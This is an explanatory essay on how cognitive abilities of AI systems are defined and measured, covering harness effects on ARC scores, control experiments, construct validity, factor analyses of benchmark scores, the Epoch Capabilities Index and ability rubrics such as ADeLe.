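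ARC Prize considers Standard scores comparable because every provider's model gets the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%.

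The comparable figure may not be the better estimate of an ability. ARC Prize says that the benchmark tests exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Note-taking is not on this list, so coping with the loss of earlier reasoning looks like an auxiliary demand, and 99.9% would be closer to the abilities of interest. But ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where the model must decide what to remember, which would make that decision part of the test. Either reading is defensible, as long as anyone quoting a score also names the harness.

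### Successes without the ability

A horse called Clever Hans became famous in Germany in 1904 for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the story in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse was reading facial expressions that told him when to stop tapping, so his correct answers were not evidence that he could count.

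On the text versions of the ConceptARC puzzles, o3 produced the correct grid slightly more often than the human participants, who scored 73%. But that figure counts only first attempts. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) gives an overall accuracy of 91% for the same human study.

The rules behind the correct grids differed more. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent numbers, sort them and take the second smallest. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it depended on the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours. Beger and colleagues found that about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because they could not classify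 roughly 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids. People also saw the puzzles as images, so they had no colour codes to exploit.

Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, has produced a similar argument. In a typical false-belief story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she cannot see into. Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could correctly predict that Sam would expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) tested altered versions of such stories. In one, the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. It seemed to be completing a familiar story rather than working out what Sam knew.

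Failures on the altered stories need to be interpreted as carefully as the earlier successes. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi and colleagues (2024) changed the stories to say explicitly that someone who looks at a transparent bag recognises what is in it. Models then continued to perform well, which suggests that they had missed a fact about transparent bags rather than about beliefs. The models tested are now old, so the experiments are useful for their method. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) raises the more lasting objection that models may have seen both the standard false-belief stories and the expected answers in training.

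### Ruling out other explanations

Mitchell proposes six principles, drawn largely from research on babies and animals, for testing cognitive abilities more rigorously. The principles are to watch for one's own tendency to see machines as human, design control experiments, vary the items, investigate how the system gets its answers, distinguish competence from performance, and analyse failures while taking negative results seriously. Mitchell published an article on the subject, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models*, in *AI Magazine* in 2026.

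An evaluator can first list the ways a system might succeed without the ability or fail despite having it, and then build control items that distinguish between these explanations. Ideally, a control item differs from the original only in its demand for the ability. To test whether a self-driving car can judge gaps in traffic, an evaluator might use two junctions that look the same except that the gap is long enough at one and too short at the other. A program that always pulls out after three seconds would pass at the junction with the longer gap and fail at the other.

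Kosinski used control items in a later study, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024). Each of his 40 tasks combined a false-belief story with three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, plus reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to pass. If each story has two possible answers, a model that guesses would pass only 0.4% of the time. GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, and GPT-3.5 passed 20%. Passing these tasks is much stronger evidence of theory of mind than success on single stories, because a model that always gave the false-belief answer would fail every task.

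The evaluator then varies features that should make no difference to someone with the ability. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?", but with some letters of the alphabet reordered. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, while the models did substantially worse. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis that includes the irrelevant remark that five of them were smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but a solver who subtracts the small kiwis gets 185. All the models that Apple researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such remarks. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* mentions a study of 11 language models in which a change of format, reordering the multiple-choice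 answers, could also affect performance.

Variants of one task may still share a flaw, so the next step is to use several dissimilar tasks. On the ordinary test in the table at the start of this section, one success raises the probability that a driver has the ability from 50% to 82%. Success on a second test with the same slip and guess probabilities raises it to 95%, but only if errors on the two tests are independent. If the same shortcut always works on both, the second success adds no evidence. Map reading and a driving simulator would therefore be a better pair than two sets of similar junctions.

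Finally, the evaluator examines the errors, since two systems with the same score may fail for different reasons. A model that understands a ConceptARC rule but draws a grid of the wrong size needs better vision, while a model that states the wrong rule has a different problem. Mitchell also cites a study in which GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct output was unlikely text, even though the task was otherwise equivalent, which suggested that the mistakes came from how the model had learned to predict text.

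Control items can only exclude explanations that someone has thought of. In 2007, Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. They had controlled for several other explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. In 2012, Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scene. Babies preferred the hinderer when the bounce was in the pushing scene instead, and showed no preference when it was in both. Hamlin replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

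Repeated failure also makes a missing ability more probable without proving it, because the model might succeed in a format the evaluator has not tried. Asking the model how it solved an item does not settle whether it has the ability either. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid in over 90% of the cases they checked, but a rule can match an answer without having produced it. Mitchell calls such reports a first approximation.

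A system could also pass every control item by a method that no human uses. That system has spatial ability if the term means whatever lets a driver succeed across a wide range of spatial tasks. But if the term means a particular internal process, such as maintaining a mental map, the results don't show whether the system has that process.

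## Is an ability a real property of a system or a summary of its scores?

Hernández-Orallo defines an ability as a property of a system, which leaves open what kind of property it is. Spatial ability might be something inside a driver that produces good results on maps and at junctions, or it might be a convenient name for those results. A test can mismeasure the ability only in the first case, because in the second the ability is nothing more than the results.

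### Four views of a construct

Operationalism identifies a concept with the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed it in 1927, after Einstein had shown that "simultaneous" has no clear meaning for distant events until someone specifies how to check it. The psychologist Edwin Boring had written in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Under this view, a self-driving system's spatial ability is its score on a particular simulator. Anyone with the simulator can check the score, and agreement on the score settles any dispute about the ability.

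The drawback is that a second simulator would measure a second ability, so two tests could never agree or disagree about the same one. A test also couldn't be flawed. Clever Hans, the horse that tapped out correct answers to sums only when he could see someone who knew them, would count as having the arithmetical ability defined by that test. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, add that a benchmark can't be part of the definition of an ability, because most abilities people care about have no benchmark. Some, such as organising one user's calendar, may never have a widely accepted one.

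In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued instead that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predicted relations with other constructs and with things people can observe. A theory of spatial ability might predict that drivers who have more of it read maps better and turn across traffic more easily, but don't necessarily know more words. Each confirmed prediction supports both the theory and the test. Researchers can therefore use several tests to study an ability before they know what produces it. But when a prediction fails, they can't tell from the network alone whether the test or the theory is at fault. A network with only a few vague predictions also fits many constructs.

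*The Concept of Validity* (2004), by Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden, objects that a network of relations is not enough to make a test valid. It argues that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in the attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the liquid inside it expand, not because its readings correlate with ice-cream sales. This realist view gives the clearest account of how a test can be wrong, but it requires researchers to find the attribute and show how it produces the scores. That may be easier for AI systems than for people, since researchers can change a model's internals and see how its scores change.

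Pragmatists keep a construct as long as it helps people explain and predict. Engineers use a lorry's centre of gravity to predict whether the lorry will tip over on a bend, although no part of the lorry is its centre of gravity. An ability could be useful in the same way, and evaluators often have to make decisions about a system before anyone understands how it works. But two lists of abilities may predict equally well, and pragmatists would then have no reason to call either one correct. A construct may also stop predicting when developers change how they train models, and someone who never found out why it worked will have no warning.

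These views differ on whether the program that stored the right moment to turn at a thousand junctions has spatial ability. An operationalist who defines spatial ability by those junctions must say that it does. Cronbach and Meehl could reply that a system with spatial ability should also be able to read maps, which this program can't do. Borsboom and his colleagues could say that stored answers, not spatial ability, caused the scores, and a pragmatist could say that the scores don't predict how the program will do at a junction it hasn't stored. The pragmatist and the realist would disagree about a system that succeeded everywhere by a method no human uses, because only the realist asks whether the cause of its scores is the same attribute that people have.

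### What it takes for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin analyse statements of the form "this model is able to do X". A single success may be luck, and a failure under one set of conditions may reflect performance rather than competence. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but makes mistakes in poor light.

An obvious way to allow for both is to say that a model is able to do X if it does X reliably under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis and suggest that most machine-learning practitioners assume it. They object that reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin might be sorting the vases by wear, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. They therefore propose that a model is able to do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried".

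Two-digit addition is a good test of the proposal. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever it is asked, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is right, but the model has not added anything. The orthodox analysis can exclude this case because the instruction gives the wrong answer for almost every other sum. It has more trouble with a prompt that contains the correct sum and an instruction to repeat it, which is also a prompting strategy, since Harding and Sharadin count any way of turning an item into an input as one. With such prompts, a model that could only copy would answer all 8,100 two-digit sums correctly, and would therefore be able to add according to the orthodox analysis. Harding and Sharadin's own analysis gives the right result, because the model was copying and would fail if it tried to add.

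The verdict depends on what "trying" means for something that may have no intentions. Harding and Sharadin call language models non-agents and aim to give "trying" a technical meaning. An evaluator would need evidence about how the model reached its answer, and Harding and Sharadin accept that the criteria for success can cover a model's internal states as well as its output. But they don't insist on a human method. They would find it fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence.

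They also treat the software around a model as part of the conditions, unless it stays the same in every evaluation. By that rule, ARC Prize's two harnesses were different conditions for one model, and Astra's higher score is the better evidence of what it can do.

However, adding numbers and detecting forgeries are tasks that a system can try to do, while spatial ability is not a task. The analysis therefore helps most in deciding whether a system can do a particular task, and it leaves open whether a single further property explains the system's success on many tasks.

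### Do the scores reflect the ability or make it up?

Specialists in psychological measurement call a model reflective if the construct causes the scores, and formative if the scores make up the construct. Temperature fits the reflective model because it causes the thermometer's reading. A family's socio-economic status is usually treated as formative, because researchers calculate it from income, education and occupation. The weighted average Φ is formative too, since it depends on which items and weights someone chose.

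Suppose an examiner has 20 items about road junctions and drops the five that include cyclists. If all 20 are equally good signs of spatial ability, the other 15 still measure it, only less precisely, and dropping any other five would have had the same effect. But if the examiner is interested in the total score itself, dropping those five changes what it measures. The score no longer includes coping with cyclists, even if every driver gets the same percentage as before.

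The reflective model also makes testable predictions. Items with a common cause should correlate across drivers. Among drivers with the same spatial ability, the correlation should disappear, because only unrelated errors remain. The parts of a formative construct don't have to correlate. For example, some people have a high income and little education.

### The latent factor model

The usual mathematical form of the reflective model is the latent factor model. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes it as

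$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of a system's scores on several tests, and f is a shorter list of its levels on the underlying factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The errors e cover everything specific to a single test, such as confusing wording.

If there is only one factor, a test score equals a loading times the factor, plus an error. Suppose a map test has a loading of 0.9 on spatial ability and a junction test has a loading of 0.8, with all quantities measured in standard deviations from the mean. A driver whose spatial ability is one standard deviation above the mean should score 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the map test. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Researchers have to do the reverse and work out the loadings from the correlations.

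Burnell, Hao and colleagues calculated correlations of this kind across 29 language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). Their tests included GSM8K and MATH, which consist of mathematics problems; NaturalQuestions, which consists of questions about Wikipedia passages; and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene.

| | GSM8K | MATH | NaturalQuestions | HellaSwag |
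|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.67 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.91 |
| HellaSwag | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 1 |

A single factor can't produce this table. If it did, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. The four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and multiplying the two pairs' correlations would give the same result each time, the product of all four loadings. But pairing similar tests gives 0.96 × 0.91 = 0.87, while the mixed pairings give 0.67 × 0.57 = 0.38 and 0.50 × 0.72 = 0.36. Two factors fit much better, one for the mathematics tests and one for the other two. The correlation between the factors would be about 0.65, which is roughly the square root of 0.38 / 0.87 or of 0.36 / 0.87.

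The table also illustrates two requirements researchers use to check whether tests measure what they should. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability correlate strongly with each other, as GSM8K and MATH do. Discriminant validity means that they correlate less strongly with tests of other abilities. Evaluators need both, Kearns explains, because if scores on one mathematics benchmark predicted scores on another no better than they predicted scores on geography trivia, there would be no reason to speak of mathematical ability rather than a general tendency to do well on benchmarks.

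These four tests meet both requirements, but some other choices would not have. Among the same 29 models, GSM8K has a correlation of 0.89 with CivilComments, which tests whether models can recognise toxic comments. That is almost as high as GSM8K's correlation with MATH, although Burnell and colleagues had classified CivilComments as a comprehension task.

### Factor studies of language models

Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variance in the models' scores. The researchers interpreted these factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text).

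Models trained to follow instructions tended to have higher reasoning scores and lower language-modelling scores, which is some evidence that the factors are more than arbitrary groupings. But the factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, on a scale where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second method also found three factors, but it used the same 29 language models. Burnell and colleagues also warned that the result depends on which tasks they included.

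Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, came to a different conclusion. Ilić's original version found only one general factor. The updated version, with data from March 2024, covers 591 models and 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests in advance into four abilities from a theory of human intelligence, but the four-ability model produced impossible values. Their final model has a general factor, which accounts for about 66% of the variance, and a weaker factor for knowledge and reading.

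Some of the correlations show how little the tests discriminated between abilities. A set of items on statistics, algebra and econometrics correlated more strongly with questions about health (0.86) than with GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics (0.80). The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of items from the same elementary mathematics test, one meant to measure reasoning and the other mathematical knowledge. Chance errors probably lowered that figure because both sets were short, but it still gives no support to the labels.

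A third analysis, Burnham's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Epoch AI, 2025), uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much of the variance as possible. Unlike the factor model, it has no separate term for errors. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on it were good at tasks such as operating a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from similar results, which may have made the data look more orderly than they were.

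One study found three factors, another found a strong factor and a weaker one, and the third found a strong component and a doubtful one. *ADELE technical blog*, which accompanies a rival method that rates the demands of test items, attributes the disagreement partly to the choice of tests. Factor analysis needs tests that cover most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a collection for people. None of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study measured spatial ability, for example, so the study could not have found a spatial factor.

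### Abilities without factors and factors without abilities

Even a perfect collection of tests would not reveal an ability that every model has to the same degree. With one factor, the covariance of two tests, which measures how far their scores vary together, is

$$\text{cov}(x_1, x_2) = l_1 \, l_2 \, \text{var}(f)$$

where l₁ and l₂ are the loadings and var(f) is the variance of the factor across the systems. If all the systems have the same level, the variance is 0, and so is the covariance. The ability raises everyone's scores equally and leaves no trace in the correlations. A factor analysis of adult drivers would therefore not find object permanence, even though a driver who lacked it would be dangerous. Evaluators can only detect such an ability by including systems that lack it or by comparing items that demand it with items that don't, which is possible with one system's results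 alone.

The opposite mistake is to infer a single ability from a strong factor. Suppose half the models in a sample are small and average 30% in both mathematics and reading, while the other half are large and average 70% in both. Within each half, the two scores are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The correlation across the whole sample is still 0.8, because the difference between the halves accounts for 400 of the 500 units of variance in each test.

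Burnham describes two possible explanations for the strong first component. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. He considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although it could also be compatible with strong transfer between tasks.

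Kearns tested whether the general factor is a measure of model size. The thesis uses 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and keeping track of objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters could predict. Size explains some of the tendency for scores to rise together, but probably not most of it.

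Kearns then compared factor models with and without size as an influence on the factors. The full model also transforms the scores to stretch the scale at both ends, because scores level off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

| Factor model | Largest factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores, without size | 72% | 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41% | 37% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41% | 36% |

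The percentages are shares of the variance that the factors explain together. Kearns concludes from the first and last rows that size had created the illusion of a dominant factor. But in the middle row, that factor is already gone once the scores are transformed, before size is added to the model. Adding size improved two measures that weigh fit against complexity, but made the other measures of fit slightly worse.

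Even a correlation with size would not have shown that the general factor is unreal, because more parameters might give a model more real general ability. Ilić and Gignac interpret the connection this way. Similarly, a room's temperature depends on the heating, but a thermometer in the room still measures temperature.

Kearns also predicted scores on tasks that the model had not used. The full model had a lower average error than principal component analysis, 1.16 compared with 1.47, and did better on 12 of the 19 tasks. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task. A pragmatist would therefore have little reason yet to prefer these factors. A realist would have less, because the data are observational and, as Kearns acknowledges, can't show that the factors cause the scores. Kearns suggests experiments that intervene on the parts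 of a network linked to an ability.

### What a single scale can show

The Epoch Capabilities Index starts from the assumption that ability has one dimension, and combines scores from 39 benchmarks into one number for each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on the same scale. Each benchmark has a logistic curve that gives the expected score for a model with a given index value. According to Epoch AI, when the curve is steep, a small rise in the index brings a large rise in the score, so models are likely to reach the top of that benchmark quickly.

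The index lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, models tested on both can connect the two. This is useful because models keep reaching the top of existing benchmarks, and the scores then no longer distinguish them. Burnham reports that the index also predicts individual benchmark scores well. It is therefore a good summary of overall progress, though Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the work, calls it an early attempt and lists making the underlying scores properly comparable as future work.

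The distances between models on the index are harder to interpret than their order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. If Epoch AI squared every index value and redrew every curve to match, the predicted scores would stay the same but the gaps between models would change. Equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if we assume the curves have a particular shape.

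The index also cannot show whether there is one general ability, because a method that fits one dimension will always return one. Two models with the same index value may have different strengths. One might be better at operating a computer and the other at interpreting images, so a buyer who needs one of these abilities could not use the index to choose between them.

Epoch AI could get some evidence on this question by recalculating the index with different selections of benchmarks. If one ability caused all the scores, a new selection would change how precise the values are but would not systematically favour any developer's models. Burnham's second component suggests that some selections would favour particular developers. For example, adding many vision benchmarks would probably lower the values of the 2024 and 2025 Claude models relative to GPT-5. To the extent that the values depend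 on the selection in this way, the index is a summary of its benchmarks.

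## How is an ability defined before it is measured?

Epoch AI can calculate its index without deciding which ability the index measures, but an evaluator who wants to measure spatial ability has to define it first, because the definition determines which tasks count as evidence. The evaluator has to specify what the ability includes, such as judging distances, and what it excludes, such as remembering street names. They also have to specify what counts as having more of it, since a driver who copes with a busier junction may have more spatial ability or may just concentrate better. Finally, they have to specify which systems the definition applies to, since a definition that requires eyesight would rule out a language model that knows a junction only from a written description.

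According to the OECD's *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, an ideal list of abilities is comprehensive but short, and its abilities are easy to understand and overlap as little as possible. These aims conflict because each added ability makes the list more comprehensive but also makes overlap more likely.

### Where lists of abilities come from

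Some definitions of abilities start from everyday words. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* notes that people have long used concepts such as "smart" and "shy" to explain and predict each other's behaviour, and that psychologists have drawn on such words for over a century to identify constructs. Everyday words are useful because a buyer already has some idea of what "planning" means. But their meanings are imprecise, and they were coined to describe people.

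The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities started from test scores. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman explained this in 1904 with a single general factor. In 1938, Louis Thurstone gave college students a wider range of tests and found narrower abilities such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation. In 1966, Horn and Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge they have absorbed from their culture. Carroll reanalysed 460 datasets and in 1993 published a hierarchy with a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones at the bottom. CHC theory combines his hierarchy with Horn and Cattell's model. In the version Hernández-Orallo gives, the ten broad abilities are fluid intelligence, crystallised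 intelligence, quantitative reasoning, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed, and reaction or decision speed.

No other list has as much data behind it, but Carroll also relied partly on subjective, though informed, judgements about which tests had similar content. The OECD chapter reports criticisms that CHC theory includes too many abilities with too little justification, and that it combines retrieving knowledge with producing ideas, although only producing ideas is creative. A rival model with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities fits some datasets better. But Johnson, who helped develop it, denied that its divisions were the true ones, because "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it".

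A list of abilities derived from people may also group them wrongly for machines. Hernández-Orallo warns that different things can be counted as one human ability because they occur together in our species. For example, someone who can multiply large numbers in their head can usually understand a question about multiplication, while a calculator can only do the multiplying.

Research on animal cognition helps identify abilities that nearly all adults share, such as object permanence, which a factor study of adults would miss. The subfields of AI provide another set of names, such as problem solving, knowledge representation, learning and perception, which all have chapters in a popular textbook by Russell and Norvig. But these subfields are closely tied to AI techniques, which have changed greatly within a few decades, and Hernández-Orallo found no standard list of AI abilities to adopt.

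### Three lists for AI

Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold merged several lists in 2019, drawing on CHC theory, animal cognition, the main areas of an AI journal and two proposals for testing general AI. They matched synonyms and removed entries they did not consider proper abilities, such as processing speed. They kept two abilities separate if a system could conceivably master one while failing at the other. This left 14 abilities. Songül Tolan, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later used a rubric, a written guide for raters, to record which of the 14 a task requires. At that stage, raters could answer only yes or no for each ability.

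Google DeepMind's list is based mainly on research into human cognition. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) name ten "faculties" that they consider important for general intelligence. Eight are building blocks, while problem solving and social cognition combine several of the others. The table shows roughly how the two lists correspond.

| Hernández-Orallo and Vold's 14 abilities | Closest Google DeepMind faculties |
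|---|---|
| Visual processing; auditory processing | Perception |
| Sensorimotor interaction; navigation | Perception; generation, which includes motor control |
| Comprehension and compositional expression; communication | Perception; generation |
| Attention and search | Attention |
| Memory processes | Memory |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Learning |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | Reasoning |
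| Planning, sequential decision-making and acting | Executive functions |
| Metacognition and confidence assessment | Metacognition |
| Mind modelling and social interaction; emotion and self-control | Social cognition; executive functions |
| No single counterpart | Problem solving |

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, have nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. By contrast, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind left out creativity as a faculty, because they doubted that anyone could isolate it and judge it objectively. They covered some of the processes behind it under other headings.

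Prunty and colleagues write that their list of 18 abilities agrees substantially with all three. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the lists are not independent. Hernández-Orallo helped write the Prunty study, and the Google DeepMind researchers thank him for feedback.

The lists also rest on different ideas of when two abilities are distinct. One of Hernández-Orallo's principles is to separate abilities that could rely on different mechanisms, such as deductive and inductive inference. The Google DeepMind researchers want to describe what a system can accomplish, regardless of how it does so. But under their definition of reasoning, automatic pattern matching typically does not count, so an evaluator must learn something about how the system reached its answer.

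### Attention and memory across the lists

Two evaluators can mean different things by a system's "attention". Suppose a driver is looking for a turning on a busy street. Spotting the sign among the shopfronts fits "attention and search" in the list of 14 abilities. Noticing a child who runs into the road fits less well there, because the driver was not looking for one, but Google DeepMind's list includes it as stimulus-driven attention. Ignoring a ringing phone is closest to Prunty and colleagues' "attention and inhibitory control", which they define as controlling behaviours or thoughts to focus on the task at hand. The list of 14 instead puts controlling impulses under "emotion and self-control".

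CHC theory has no broad ability called attention. The OECD chapter reports that attention, working memory and executive function overlap strongly with fluid intelligence in people. A psychologist might therefore see little reason to measure attention separately, but the overlap may not exist in machines.

The lists differ even more on memory. It is one ability in the list of 14, while Google DeepMind's list divides it into memory for facts, events, skills and intentions, and adds the ability to forget outdated information. Prunty and colleagues list the same four kinds of memory as separate abilities, without forgetting, and count working memory as a fifth under executive control. The OECD chapter suggests leaving memory out of AI tests, partly because technology has reduced the need to memorise arbitrary words and symbols. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive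 Power* also calls working memory not very insightful for AI systems. Prunty, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both that paper and the Prunty study that includes working memory, so the same researchers have used different lists.

Speed raises a similar problem. The OECD chapter would leave out human tests of processing speed because they are mostly easy versions of other tests with a time limit. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not count speed as a faculty, since it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking. They still want evaluators to measure it, because a self-driving car has to identify a hazard in time to avoid it.

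### How a rubric turns a concept into levels

ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is a set of 16,108 benchmark items, each rated for what it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* starts from the list of 14 abilities, leaves out those that don't apply to text, such as auditory processing, and divides some of the others. This gives 11 scales for cognitive abilities. Five more scales cover knowledge, such as knowledge of the natural sciences or of everyday life. Each scale has a rubric that describes the concept and six levels, from 0 to 5+, with three examples at each level.

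The rubric for "attention and scan" covers finding and following specific things among distractions. It excludes working out which information is relevant, a skill with its own scale under metacognition. The level rises with more distractions, a larger area to search and a scene that keeps changing.

| Level | One of the rubric's examples |
|---|---|
| 0, none | Say whether Madrid is the capital of Spain |
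| 1, very low | Find the only blue car in a car park full of red cars |
| 2, low | Find who is wearing glasses in a professional photo of ten students in two rows |
| 3, intermediate | Find everyone wearing glasses in a casual photo of 15 people at a barbecue |
| 4, high | Find ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport |
| 5+, very high | Follow two players through a whole basketball game from a courtside seat |

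Another pair of examples is closer to the questions that language models receive. A question about who wrote the Queensberry rules of boxing is at level 2 when it has four answer options, each with an irrelevant remark about the person's age. The same question is at level 3 when it has eight such options and an unnecessary introduction. Both versions require the solver to know the same fact, but the longer one has more text to search through.

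Longer items can also be harder without demanding more of any ability. Ten easy additions give a solver more chances to make a mistake than one does, but they don't require more skill at arithmetic. ADeLe therefore has separate scales for volume, based on how long a competent person would need, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in places such as textbooks or websites. A further measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. These scales help evaluators separate the effects of length, familiarity and guessing from an item's demands on an ability.

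The numbers are supposed to mean the same on every scale. The researchers noticed that their levels of knowledge, which run from elementary to graduate education, roughly matched how many people could answer. At level l, the share who succeed was about

$$\frac{1}{10^{\,l-1}}$$

They then used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales, so that about one person in 100 would succeed at level 3 and about one in 1,000 at level 4. This is plausible for knowledge of chemistry but not for attention, because far more than one person in 100 can find the people wearing glasses in a photo of a barbecue. Level 3 in attention is therefore hard to compare with level 3 in chemistry.

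The researchers also intend level 6 to be twice the demand of level 3. Raters who match items to descriptions can only show that one level is higher than another, so this spacing is an assumption. Prunty and colleagues assume that difficulty increases by the same factor at each level of their scale. They do not claim that a level corresponds to a fixed share of people or that level 4 is equally demanding for two different abilities. Their weaker claim is easier to defend, but it gives evaluators less reason to say a system is better at one ability than at another.

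### Do raters agree on the levels?

Raters who understand a definition the same way should give the same item similar levels. To check the rubrics, five of the ADeLe paper's authors rated 50 items for each of its 18 scales, not counting unguessability. Three of the five rated each item independently. They then discussed every item on which their ratings differed by two or more levels, and used the majority rating for the rest. The paper attributes some of the disagreements to unfamiliar English words, gaps in the raters' knowledge, cultural differences and tiredness.

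| | Average agreement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between people, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Between the agreed ratings and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

For "attention and scan", agreement was 0.91 among people and 0.86 between people and GPT-4o, the language model that rated all the items. GPT-4o received one rubric and one item at a time, reasoned step by step and gave a level, producing 289,944 ratings in total. People needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 items on one scale, so having them rate the whole set would have been impractical.

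The results section of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes the figures for GPT-4o as rank correlations, but its methods section describes them as values of an index called r_WG. The difference matters. A rank correlation measures whether two raters put the items in the same order. The index measures how close their ratings of each item are, compared with random ratings:

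$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Here s² is the variance of the ratings an item received, and σ² is the variance expected if raters picked levels at random. With six levels, σ² is about 2.92. Two raters who differ by one level have a sample variance of 0.5, so if they did this on every item, they would still score 1 − 0.5/2.92 = 0.83. An average of 0.86 therefore means that GPT-4o's ratings were usually close to the people's, but it doesn't show that they were usually identical.

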